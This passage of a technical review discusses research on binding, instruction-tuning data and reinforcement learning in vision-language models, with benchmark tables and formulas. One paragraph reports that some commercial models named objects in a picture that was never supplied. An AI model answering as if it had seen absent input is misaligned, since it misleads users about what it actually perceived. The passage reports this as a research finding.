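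*BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) keeps CLIP frozen and trains a scorer of only about 521,000 weights that compares two candidate captions for one picture. The scorer distributes a fixed total amount of matching between the words and the patches, so giving a patch to one word leaves less of it for the others. Under ordinary attention, two words can claim the same patch without penalty. Both captions get the same total, so neither gains from being longer. Swapping the captions exactly reverses the sign of the score, which rules out a preference for whichever caption comes first.

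Song and colleagues trained the scorer on COCO and tested it on benchmarks it had not been trained on. The interval shows uncertainty from the choice of test items.

| Test | CLIP | BindCLIP | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 53.8% | 57.2% | +3.4 (2.9 to 4.1) |
| ARO, attributes | 61.6% | 63.5% | +1.8 (1.3 to 2.4) |
| SugarCrepe, all | 78.4% | 79.2% | +0.9 (0.0 to 1.7) |
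| SugarCrepe, replaced relations | 66.9% | 71.4% | +4.6 (2.1 to 6.9) |
| SugarCrepe, swapped attributes | 62.3% | 65.5% | +3.2 (−0.5 to 6.6) |
| What'sUp, both pictures in a pair | 1.0% | 4.1% | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.1) |

The gains are small, and the gain on swapped attributes could be zero. On What'sUp, BindCLIP got both pictures right in 17 of 410 pairs (4%), up from 4 pairs. Choosing randomly among each picture's four captions would get both right in about 6% of pairs. LLaVA-1.5 solves most similar pairs using patch features from a frozen CLIP encoder, so the patches contain far more spatial information than BindCLIP's scorer extracts.

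A check by Song and colleagues is more valuable than their headline scores. They added a simple word-to-patch similarity to CLIP's usual score. This baseline gained 1.8 points on SugarCrepe, twice as much as BindCLIP, but the advantage came from preferring shorter captions. On pairs of equal length, it fell below CLIP, and on replaced relations it lost 4.1 points while BindCLIP gained 3.4. Any method that reads patches could benefit from caption length in this way, so researchers need to test on pairs of equal length before they credit a gain on SugarCrepe to binding.

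In the second, they kept each word's and each patch's share of the budget but removed the matching between words and patches. Accuracy on spatial examples from the development data fell by 4.7 to 14.3 points. On ARO, accuracy fell by only 0.97 points for relations, less than a third of BindCLIP's gain there, and rose by 0.88 for attributes. The matching therefore helps the model tell where things are, but the experiment gives no sign that it helps the model tell which colour belongs to which object.

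BindCLIP leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so CLIP's own classification and retrieval scores stay the same. The added scorer chooses between two captions for a picture. It can't replace CLIP's scores because it doesn't give each picture a vector that a search engine could store.

### Predicting the caption

A more thorough change is to train the model to write the caption instead of picking it out of a batch. Tschannen and colleagues did this in 2023 with two models, Cap and CapPa. Cap's decoder predicts each word using the image features and the words before it. CapPa hides the earlier words for part of the training, so the decoder has to predict every word from the image without relying on common phrasing. The larger captioning encoder's three-point lead on GQA can't be attributed to the loss alone, because such decoders read features from the whole image rather than one summary vector.

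Their much larger lead on caption tests has another source. A captioning model scores a caption $c$ for an image $I$ by its probability, which splits into two parts:

$$\log p(c \mid I) = \log p(c) + \log \frac{p(c \mid I)}{p(c)}$$

A captioning model's score combines how likely the caption is without any picture and how much the picture changes that likelihood. The model therefore favors "the horse is eating the grass" even without the photograph. In Lo's formula, the best contrastive scorer estimates only the second part when wrong captions are drawn at random. On tests like ARO, the first part alone can be enough to pick the right caption, which explains why Tschannen and colleagues' image-blind decoder did so well there. Subtracting such a decoder's score would remove this advantage. Winoground is less vulnerable to this problem because a caption's first part is the same for both photographs.

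Current practice combines contrastive training with caption prediction. SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025, keeps SigLIP's contrastive loss and adds caption prediction and several image-based objectives during training. At test time it compares two vectors, like any other dual encoder, so its scores do not directly use a caption's probability. In Pham and colleagues' tests, it beat the original SigLIP by 6.1 points on SugarCrepe's swaps and by 9.9 on SugarCrepe++'s, and it also did better on ImageNet and in retrieval. It is the only model in the table above that improved on its predecessor in all four columns.

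This shows that a dual encoder can get better at composition without losing general ability, but not which of the added objectives was responsible. The improvement is also limited, since SigLIP 2 models were among the dual encoders that stayed near chance on Sbrolli and colleagues' scenes with three colours.

### Passing the gains on to a multimodal language model

If contrastive training limits multimodal language models through the image encoder they inherit, a better encoder should improve them. Pham and colleagues tested this by training two versions of LLaVA with the same procedure and data, one with SigLIP's image encoder and one with C²LIP's, both frozen. They scored captions by the model's prediction of whether they matched the image.

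| Model | SugarCrepe, swaps | SugarCrepe, average | SugarCrepe++, swaps | SugarCrepe++, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP alone | 65.8% | 79.5% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| LLaVA with SigLIP | 77.0% | 83.5% | 55.4% | 68.1% |
| LLaVA with C²LIP | 78.5% | 83.9% | 57.8% | 69.7% |

Changing the encoder added only 1.5 points on SugarCrepe's swaps and 2.4 on SugarCrepe++'s, while connecting the unchanged SigLIP encoder to a language model added 11.2 and 7.4. Some of the gain from the language model may come from its bias toward natural wording, particularly on SugarCrepe. Even so, most of the improvement that C²LIP's training made to the cosine scores did not add to what the language model could already extract from SigLIP's patches.

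## Experiments on instruction-tuning data

If a better image encoder adds little to a multimodal language model, the instruction tuning that follows may matter more. Critics say the questions used in instruction tuning are too simple to give models much practice in combining skills. Wu and colleagues tested this by writing questions that require combining more skills.

### Counting the skills in a question

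Wu and colleagues sort ten basic visual skills into three groups: attributes (colour and shape), recognition (objects, actions, written text, counting and the overall layout of a scene) and relations (where one object is relative to another, how objects interact and what kind of place the picture shows). They leave out mathematics, coding and cultural knowledge, which need information from outside the picture. The complexity $k$ of a question is the number of the ten skills it requires.

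The question "What color is the car?" has a $k$ of 2, because the model must recognise the car and name its colour. "What color is the object on the left side of the car?" adds a spatial relationship, so its $k$ is 3. Suppose the photograph shows only a blue dog to the left of a red car. The model can ignore the direction in the second question, since the dog is the only object that is not the car. If there is also a green bin to the right of the car, a model that ignores direction has to split its probability between "blue" and "green", which gives a loss of log 2. Using the direction now lowers the loss.

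The measure also differs from the number of reasoning steps. Asking about the object to the left of the object to the left of the car adds a step but no new skill, so $k$ stays at 3. "Describe this photo in detail" gets a $k$ of 10, although describing a scene needs no chain of inferences. Still, $k$ is somewhat related to difficulty. On TextVQA, a test about text in photographs, LLaVA-1.5 answered 46.4% of questions correctly at a $k$ of 1, 45.6% at 2 and 39.8% at 3.

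Gemini 2.0 Flash estimated $k$ for 5,400 questions about 1,000 random images from LLaVA-665K. The average was 1.95, with 77% of questions needing two skills or fewer and about 1% needing none. This supports the first half of the critics' third premise, that the questions are mostly simple, at least for the LLaVA data. The estimates don't show whether that simplicity limits the trained model.

### Writing questions that need more skills

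In a first trial, Wu and colleagues had Gemini identify the skills that each question in a small part of the LLaVA data used, then write a new question that needed one more skill, chosen at random. As a control, Gemini rewrote the same questions without adding a skill. The model trained on the harder questions did better on later tests than the one trained on the control questions, so the gain did not come from Gemini's rewriting alone.

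COMPACT, the full recipe, has four steps:

1. **Choose skills.** For each image, a program draws one, two or three of the ten skills, favouring those not yet used for that image.
2. **Write the question.** Gemini writes a single question that needs all the chosen skills, a short answer, and a score for its own confidence. The instructions forbid questions that a reader could answer without the picture, and questions that merely join two simpler ones, such as "What color is the car, and where is it located?"
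3. **Check it.** The program discards answers such as "unknown", confidence scores below 70%, and questions that share more than 60% of their words with an earlier one. Gemini then checks that the question really needs the chosen skills. These filters rejected about 21% of the questions.
4. **Mix the data.** Wu and colleagues combine 32,000 of the new examples with a random 5% of LLaVA-665K, about 33,000 examples, which teaches the model the answer formats that benchmarks expect.

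The new questions have an average $k$ of 2.89 and cost $86.50 to generate. The checks missed some problems, including wrong answers where Gemini misread the picture, and three-skill questions that people also find hard.

COMPACT's answers average 1.7 tokens, compared with 21.7 in the LLaVA data. For the question about the object to the left of the car, the loss therefore covers little more than the word "blue". It does not distinguish between failing to find the car, looking to the wrong side and misreading the dog's colour. COMPACT trains the model on questions that combine skills, but does not supervise the intermediate steps.

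### Results on eight benchmarks

Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on several data sets, starting from the version without instruction tuning. EL2N, an older way of choosing data, ranks examples by the size of the model's error on them. The last row averages each model's scores as percentages of the scores from training on the full data.

| Benchmark | Full data, 665,000 | Random, 65,000 | EL2N, 65,000 | COMPACT, 65,000 |
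|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 20.8 | 20.1 | 20.5 | 23.7 |
| MM-Vet (mixed skills) | 29.2 | 30.5 | 33.5 | 31.7 |
| SeedBench2Plus (charts, maps) | 41.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| MMStar (perception and reasoning) | 35.1 | 34.1 | 33.8 | 36.1 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 47.0 | 42.9 | 42.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild (open questions) | 68.5 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 64.5 |
| MME (mostly perception) | 1,478 | 1,328 | 1,379 | 1,380 |
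| CV-Bench (position, count, depth) | 60.9 | 54.7 | 50.9 | 55.3 |
| Average relative score | 100% | 95.4% | 97.1% | 100.2% |

COMPACT matches the full data on average with a tenth of the examples, but it does better on four benchmarks and worse on the other four. InfoVQA has the largest gain, and without it the average would be 98.2%.

The rise on MM-Vet from 29.2 to 31.7 should be read with the same care. A random subset of the same size reached 30.5, so about half of the rise comes from training on less of the LLaVA data, and EL2N did better still without any new questions. CV-Bench is the closest of the eight benchmarks to the question about the object beside the car, because it tests position, number, distance and depth. COMPACT scored 5.6 points below the full data on CV-Bench and only 0.6 above the random subset.

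To isolate the effect of complexity, Wu and colleagues had Gemini write 16,000 examples that matched LLaVA's mix of skills and complexity. They added the same 5% of LLaVA data and compared the result with COMPACT at the same size. The random subset reached 96.3% of the full-data average, the matched set 97.6% and COMPACT 98.8%. About half of COMPACT's gain over the random subset therefore came from its more complex questions.

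That half comes from three benchmarks, MM-Vet, CV-Bench and MME, where COMPACT beat the matched questions by 4% to 7%. It was slightly behind on the other five. On InfoVQA the matched questions scored 22.8 and COMPACT 22.7, compared with 20.3 for the random subset, so complexity doesn't explain the largest gain in the main table. That gain may come from the short answers, which suit questions about a single figure in an infographic.

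The clearest evidence that harder training questions help comes from sorting MMStar's questions by $k$, the number of skills each requires. Wu and colleagues compared training on questions written for one to three skills with training only on one-skill questions. The mixed set gave about the same score on one-skill test questions (0.5% lower), but did 3.6% better on two-skill questions, 22.7% better on three-skill questions and 33.5% better on four-skill questions. MMStar has only 1,500 questions, so the last two groups may be small, but the gain grows steadily with complexity. Training on the mixture also worked better on average than training only on three-skill questions.

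Training on questions that require several skills helps with similar questions, but it has little effect on general benchmarks. The results do not show that simple questions are the main obstacle to multi-step reasoning. When an open 4-billion-parameter model wrote the questions instead of Gemini, the average fell to 98.3%, which suggests that how well the questions are written matters about as much as how many skills they require.

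### Questions that a model can answer without the picture

A question can need three skills on paper and still have an answer that a model could guess. Three groups have measured how often this happens, using nearly the same quantity:

$$G = \log p(A \mid I, Q) - \log p(A \mid Q)$$

Here $A$ is the correct answer, $Q$ the question and $I$ the image. $G$ is the amount by which including the image lowers the loss. The groups estimate the second term by hiding the image, blurring it or replacing it with noise.

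As an invented example, a model might give "red" a probability of 0.4 as the colour of a car without the photograph and 0.9 with it, so $G$ is 0.81. For the colour of grass, the probability of "green" might rise only from 0.95 to 0.97, so $G$ is 0.02. Training on the second question teaches the model almost nothing about using the image.

Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, computed this score for the LLaVA-665K examples and found some negative scores. One example pairs a picture of a furnished room with a question about whether the scene is outdoors, and the recorded answer is yes. It scored −1.21 because the model predicted this wrong answer better without the picture. Dong and colleagues discarded examples at or below zero, grouped the rest by type of question and kept the highest-scoring ones in each group. Training on the selected examples, 15% of the data, gave 100.2% of the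 full-data average over ten benchmarks. The same method gave 115.8% on the Vision-Flan instruction set.

COMPACT's questions also had to depend on the picture, so part of its gain could come from this requirement rather than from combining skills. But a high $G$ does not show that a question requires binding or reasoning. A model that cannot match the two colours to their objects still gives "red" a probability of 0.5, up from 0.4 without the picture. The highest-scoring example that Dong and colleagues print asks the model to describe image regions given by coordinates, which mainly tests recognition and location.

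Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, applied the measure to individual answer words in LLaVA-1.5's training data. Adding the image lowered the loss by 6.08 on "black" and 5.10 on "standing", but by only 0.01 on "of". The usual loss gives all these words equal weight, so Lee and Hwang train only on the words and examples with high scores. They report that the model then uses the image better, with much less training text. They say the high-scoring words include spatial relations, but the eight examples they list are colours, postures, activities and "crowd".

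Their scores also raise doubts about GQA, a common test. Adding the image raised the model's loss on GQA more often than it lowered it. They measured this before instruction tuning, when the model could match pictures to captions but had little practice answering questions. Even so, a good GQA score is weaker evidence of visual reasoning if text alone often predicts the answer.

Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, changed the loss and left the data alone. Besides the answer, their method trains the model to predict the question from the image:

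$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(Q \mid I) - \log p(A \mid I, Q)$$

A model cannot easily predict the question "What colour is the car?" without noticing the car in the image. Zhou and colleagues leave out system text and stock instructions about the answer format, which don't describe the image. On the data they examined, their method increased the image's contribution to the answer by 9%.

They trained five models this way and compared each with standard tuning. The average gains were 11.5% to 17.6% on captioning and 3.9% to 8.8% on charts, documents and text in images. Gains were smaller on three broad tests that include reasoning (0.4% to 3.7%) and on general question answering (0.2% to 1.5%). GQA scores fell for three of the five models. Discouraging guesses therefore mainly improved how well the models perceived and described images, with little sign of better reasoning. Zhou and colleagues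 suggest that part of the captioning gain comes from retaining skill learned in the first training stage, skill that standard instruction tuning erodes.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) showed that guessing can also raise benchmark scores. The researchers gave two models a first round of instruction tuning without the images, then the usual round with them. Both models' average scores rose by 0.9 points. Scores on questions that draw on knowledge rose by about 2 points, while scores on charts and text in images fell by 0.7 and 1.0. Han and colleagues advise against the method because it trains a model to answer when it has seen nothing. Several commercial models of 2025 already did this. When the researchers asked which of four things was visible in a picture they had not supplied, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each named one, while Claude Sonnet 4 asked for the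 image.

### What the language model brings with it

If a multimodal model learns to reason mostly before it is trained on images, simple instruction data would matter less than the critics suppose. Han and colleagues investigated this by training language models from scratch on different kinds of text, then attaching an image encoder to each and tuning them all in the same way.

In one series of experiments, Han and colleagues varied the share of text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science. Scores on visual benchmarks rose as the share grew to 75%. The effect of text that describes the visible world levelled off after a small amount. They repeated the test with three image encoders, two of which had been trained on images without captions. Scores on the benchmarks they class as reasoning-heavy improved in nearly the same way with all three, whereas scores on perception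 benchmarks depended more on the encoder.

They also asked models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. When the share of text that involves reasoning about code increased from 0 to 100%, the proportion of sound explanations rose from 4.5% to 9.5%, and their average length from 8 to 53 words. Most explanations were still unsound, so the transfer from text to pictures is real but weak in models of this size.

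To find out what instruction tuning adds, Han and colleagues removed parts of its data. A small multimodal model sorted 5 million image-text examples into 1.8 million for perception, 0.6 million for reasoning and 2.6 million others. Removing the perception examples lowered scores the most, especially on charts, text in images and general questions. Removing the reasoning examples lowered scores modestly on the reasoning-heavy benchmarks and slightly elsewhere. Han and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from language pre-training and perception mainly from instruction tuning.

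Three features of the experiment weaken this conclusion:

- It removed three times as many perception examples as reasoning examples, so a larger loss is to be expected.
- The instructions for sorting reserved the reasoning label for complex analytical tasks that need advanced theory. A question about the object to the left of the car would probably have landed in another group.
- The model began at 25.75% on the knowledge benchmarks, several of which are mostly multiple choice. That is close to guessing among four options and left little room for a loss.

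A larger trial also fits the conclusion poorly. Han and colleagues trained two language models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, one with a larger share of reasoning text. After the same visual tuning, that model gained 2.7 points on general questions and 2.1 on charts and text in images, but only 0.7 on knowledge questions and 0.3 on the vision-centric group, which includes spatial tasks. Reasoning text helped mostly on the benchmarks that Han and colleagues associate with perception.

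*Downscaling Intelligence* (2025) provides separate evidence for the role of the language model. In its system, one module extracts information from the picture as text, and a text-only Qwen3 model answers from that text. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen3 model improved answers on unfamiliar visual tasks at every model size, although the model had never trained on visual data. Reasoning learned from text can therefore help answer visual questions, provided the first module puts the relevant information into words.

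Work on the inside of these models points to a similar division of labour. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, compared how a model represents a question about a picture with how it represents the same question when a caption replaces the picture. For each item, they found its nearest neighbour among the picture versions, then looked up how close that neighbour was among the caption versions:

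$$\Delta = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

$N$ is the number of items, and $r_i$ is the neighbour's rank among the caption versions. If the two sets of representations are unrelated, the average rank is $N/2$ and $\Delta$ is about 1. If the pictures and captions are arranged alike, $\Delta$ is close to 0. Instruction tuning reduced $\Delta$ sharply in the middle layers of the language model. Those layers also held most of the information about the category of the pictured object, and disabling them for image features reduced performance the most. In all the models tested, removing the image features from the first six layers preserved more than 90% of performance.

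Palacios and colleagues infer that instruction tuning mainly connects image features to concepts that the language model already has. To test this, they tuned only 11 middle layers of LLaVA's 32 and got 98.9% of the performance of full tuning, whereas tuning only the other 21 gave 93.7%. Tuning the middle layers also gave better results on ARO and SugarCrepe combined, at 101.1% against 95.1%. For a second model, LLaVA-OneVision, the two choices of layers gave nearly equal results on those tests, at 100.3% and 100.5%.

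Connecting pictures to known concepts is closer to perception than to reasoning, but the experiment does not test whether the connection preserves binding. Among 3,000 ordinary prompts, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a red car and a blue dog is unlikely to be a prompt with the colours swapped, so a model could reach a low $\Delta$ without keeping track of which colour belongs to which object.

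### Reasoning scores after further tuning

The results of Han and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues bear on the claim that instruction tuning trains mostly perception, not on the separate claim that it damages reasoning. A model's perception could improve while its reasoning stayed the same. Testing whether tuning damages reasoning requires measuring the same model before and after.

Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report such a comparison in *Fill the GAP*, which mainly presents a method that lets a model produce image-like vectors while it reasons. As a control, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the same examples without those vectors. They call this control dense-caption tuning because its training text includes detailed descriptions of the pictures.

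| Test | Qwen2.5-VL | After dense-caption tuning |
|---|---|---|
| HRBench4K (fine detail) | 68.1 | 69.4 |
| MMStar | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite, all | 44.4 | 47.7 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite, reasoning questions | 37.6 | 42.4 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 68.5 | 67.7 |
| WeMath, strict scoring | 36.3 | 28.6 |
| WeMath, loose scoring | 53.1 | 45.4 |
| Perception average | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| Reasoning average | 52.6 | 47.2 |

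Miao and colleagues attribute the fall in the reasoning average to a mismatch between descriptive training text and multi-step problems. The fall comes almost entirely from WeMath, a test of visual mathematics whose two scores both count towards the average. After tuning, the MathVista score fell by only 0.8 points, and the score on MME-RealWorld-Lite's reasoning questions about real-world images, which counts towards the perception average, rose by 4.8.

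The descriptions may not have caused even the WeMath result. Miao and colleagues retrained another method for reasoning with image-like vectors on the same examples, and its WeMath score also fell. Its reasoning average was 49.7, compared with 49.2 for one version of their own method. Qwen2.5-VL had already gone through extensive instruction tuning, so any further training on about 33,000 examples might have disturbed what it had learned. The comparison also covers only one starting model.

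*CycleCap* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that training on descriptions is harmful in general. Its method fine-tunes multimodal models solely on captioning. The tuned models scored about the same as the originals on several tests of perception and reasoning, including the university-level problems of MMMU, with small improvements on some. The method is self-supervised and needs no reference captions, so it may change a model less than training it to imitate long written descriptions does.

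*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) states that visual instruction tuning can impair a model's reasoning on text, particularly in mathematics, depending on the base language model. That would be damage in the strict sense, because the language model had the ability before it was trained on images.

One possible remedy is to include the reasoning steps in the training answers, so that the loss covers them as well as the final answer. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied this in three families of models in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Before any such tuning, asking the models to reason step by step often gave worse answers than asking for the answer directly. The models tended to settle on an answer too early and made little direct use of the image while writing their reasoning.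 Tuning on step-by-step answers only partly corrected both faults, and it often made the models rely more on the text and less on the image. Sinha and colleagues then added a loss term that rewards delaying the answer and continuing to attend to the image. Across six models and three visual reasoning benchmarks, this worked better than standard tuning on the same kind of answers.

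## Experiments with reinforcement learning on multi-step visual problems

Supervised tuning on step-by-step answers teaches a model to imitate reasoning that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes its own steps, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and training makes the steps that led to a correct answer more likely. If paired supervision left models without practice in multi-step reasoning, this training should supply it, and comparing models before and after should show what was missing.

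### One update on a chart question

Most studies of this kind use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and each response earns a reward. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, give 1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in that format and 0 for anything else. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

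$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of every token in a response when the response's advantage $A_i$ is positive and lowers it when $A_i$ is negative. A cap limits how much one update can change the model, and many versions also penalise drift from the starting model.

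Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 25 in 2021 and 40 in 2023, and the question is how much sales rose. The model writes four responses.

| Response | Reading of the bars | Subtraction | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 and 40 (right) | right | 15 | 1.0 | +1 |
| 2 | 30 and 45 (wrong) | right | 15 | 1.0 | +1 |
| 3 | 25 and 40 (right) | wrong | 25 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 4 | 20 and 40 (wrong) | right | 20 | 0.1 | −1 |

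Response 2 misreads both bars by the same amount, so the errors cancel and the response earns the full reward. Response 3 reads the chart correctly but subtracts wrongly, and training makes both steps less likely. If the responses are equally long, the increase and decrease in the likelihood of the correct reading cancel out, and the only reading that becomes more likely is the wrong one in response 2. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) identifies a key limitation of the method as its use of a single reward at the end, which credits every step equally, whether or not the step was right.

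Over many questions, correct readings lead to correct answers more often than wrong ones do, so the reward still favours them on average. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, measured how strongly. They drew Sudoku and graph-colouring puzzles as pictures and had two small open models transcribe each picture before solving it, so that a program could check the two parts separately. The correlation between the reward and correct reasoning was 0.65 to 1.00. For correct transcription it was only 0.34 to 0.43. (In the chart example, the figures are 0.58 for the subtraction and zero for the reading.)

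In GRPO, the reward depends only on the answer, like the loss on a short supervised answer, but the training adjusts the steps the model wrote to reach it. The model cannot learn from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, because all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Perception Before Reasoning* that only the penalty for drifting from the starting point then remains, and it pulls the model back. GRPO therefore works by strengthening solutions that the model already finds some of the time.

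### Scores at each stage of training

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning*, studied three open training recipes, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and Revisual-R1. All three build on Qwen2.5-VL models and have a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning. The average score on four benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic rose at each stage. To find out what had improved, Li and colleagues defined three narrower measures:

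- **Vision** is the share of general questions about pictures that the model answers correctly with the picture and incorrectly when a black image of the same size replaces it.
- **Vision-to-reasoning alignment** is the share of mathematical questions about pictures that the model answers correctly twice, once with the picture and once with a black image and a written description of the picture.
- **Reasoning** is the share of text-only mathematics problems that the model answers correctly.

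In symbols, the first two are

$$M_{\text{vis}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(i_n, p_n) = y_n \;\text{and}\; f(b_n, p_n) \neq y_n\right]$$

$$M_{\text{v2r}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(i_n, p_n) = y_n \;\text{and}\; f(b_n, d_n, p_n) = y_n\right]$$

where $f$ is the model's answer, $i_n$ the picture, $b_n$ the black image, $d_n$ the description, $p_n$ the question and $y_n$ the correct answer. The bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and as 0 otherwise.

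The black image removes questions that a model can answer from the words alone, but a model that becomes better at guessing from the question then loses points on vision, even if its vision has not changed. The alignment measure also depends on reasoning ability, because a model that reasons better will answer more of the questions correctly in both forms.

The table gives the scores for each recipe. The three "graft" columns are for a later test in which Li and colleagues copied some layers of the final model into the supervised one.

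| Recipe and measure | Starting model | After supervised stage | After reinforcement learning | Graft: middle and late layers | Graft: early and middle layers | Graft: early layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner, vision | 38 | 47 | 42 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| OpenMMReasoner, alignment | 46 | 55 | 61 | 59 | 63 | 57 |
| OpenMMReasoner, reasoning | 63 | 78 | 78 | 81 | 78 | 73 |
| MMR1, vision | 38 | 44 | 50 | 37 | 45 | 45 |
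| MMR1, alignment | 46 | 46 | 54 | 51 | 50 | 56 |
| MMR1, reasoning | 63 | 60 | 62 | 61 | 64 | 79 |
| Revisual-R1, vision | 38 | 40 | 35 | 42 | 41 | 37 |
| Revisual-R1, alignment | 46 | 56 | 59 | 59 | 58 | 56 |
| Revisual-R1, reasoning | 63 | 81 | 88 | 85 | 84 | 85 |

Reinforcement learning raised the vision score in one recipe and lowered it by five points in the other two. It left the reasoning score unchanged in one recipe and raised it by two and seven points in the others. Only the alignment score rose in all three recipes, by six, eight and three points. The benchmark average can therefore rise even when the vision score falls.

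The supervised stage improved reasoning scores more than reinforcement learning did in two of the three recipes, adding 15 points for OpenMMReasoner and 18 for Revisual-R1. In MMR1, the supervised stage lowered the reasoning score by three points.

### More attention to the picture in later layers

In a transformer, each token divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can draw on, including those that represent the picture. Li and colleagues also found that, in all three recipes, the tokens of the model's reasoning gave more attention to the picture after reinforcement learning than after the supervised stage. The increase occurred only in the middle and late layers.

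To study what the layers do, researchers divided the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B into early, middle and late thirds. They built pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the number of objects, and swapped the image tokens at one layer at a time to see where the answer changed. Simple recognition depended mostly on the early layers, while counting, locating objects and reading text also needed the middle ones. They also skipped one layer at a time on text-only mathematics and found that reasoning depended most on the late layers.

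In the grafting test, replacing the supervised model's middle and late layers with those of the final model raised alignment by three to five points and reasoning by one to four across all three recipes. Li and colleagues conclude that the useful changes lie in those layers and that other combinations give no consistent gains. Their table fits this conclusion poorly, because grafting the early and middle layers raised alignment by eight, four and two points and did not lower reasoning in any recipe. In MMR1, grafting the early layers alone raised reasoning by 19 points, to far above the fully trained model's score.

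They then repeated the reinforcement learning stage of OpenMMReasoner with one third of the layers frozen.

| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised stage | 34 | 21 | 26 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| Full reinforcement learning | 33 | 29 | 34 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| Early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
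| Middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| Late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

Li and colleagues write that freezing the late layers eliminates the improvements, but in their results the model kept six of the eight points gained on alignment and all eight gained on reasoning. Freezing the middle layers gave the best reasoning score of all, and the clearest drop was in vision. The supervised model scored 26 on reasoning in this test and 78 in the grafting test, so the two tests probably used different conditions. The uneven scores and the shift in attention are better supported, but both findings come only from Qwen models.

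Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, found a similar shift in a different setting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to play three small games and to find objects in simulated rooms, with rewards for success. At intervals they tested it on separate questions about single pictures, such as how many holes a game board contains. Accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 points. It did not improve in a copy of the starting model trained to imitate 2,400 expert games per environment.

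Probes on the image encoder stayed between 66% and 69% on the hole-counting game throughout, while probes on a middle layer of the language model rose from 81% to 92%. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, so its higher starting score means the encoder's output already held information that the encoder probe could not extract. A flat probe score therefore does not prove that the encoder stayed the same, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Li and colleagues cite a contrary study by Junha Song and others, in which reinforcement learning improved the image encoder more than supervised tuning did.

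Reinforcement learning increased attention to image tokens only slightly. On Zhang and colleagues' measure, where 1 means an average share per token, image tokens went from 0.340 to 0.358 while text tokens stayed near 2.7. To test whether attention mattered, they took the model without reinforcement learning and added a fixed bonus to the attention on image tokens in its later layers. This recovered part of the gain from reinforcement learning without changing any weights, so some of that gain came from better use of visual information the model already had.

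### The case that perception is the bottleneck

Other researchers argue that these models are now limited mainly by perception rather than reasoning. Tu and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the mistakes of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 MathVista questions. Of 308 wrong answers, 51.3% came from misreading the picture. After ordinary GRPO training, the model gave 299 wrong answers, and essentially the same share came from misreading. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that such training leaves the frequency of perception errors almost unchanged. *Perception or Reasoning* (2026) compared several models and algorithms and found that the gains from reinforcement learning were smaller where perception had more room to improve and larger where reasoning was the limit.

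Tu and colleagues also replaced the pictures with written descriptions and gave them to a text-only reasoning model. It answered 66.1% of the questions correctly with descriptions from the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model and 75.3% with those from the largest. The reasoning model was the same each time, so the nine-point difference came from the descriptions.

**Caption regularisation.** Their method, CapPO, uses such descriptions during training. For each response, it computes how differently the model would have written the same words with the description in place of the picture. One part of the method adds this discrepancy to the loss. The other part uses it to adjust the advantage by a factor

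$$w_i = \exp\left(-\beta\, D_i\, \mathrm{sgn}(A_i)\right)$$

where $D_i$ is the discrepancy of response $i$ relative to its group, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\mathrm{sgn}(A_i)$ is +1 or −1. Limits keep the factor within a set range.

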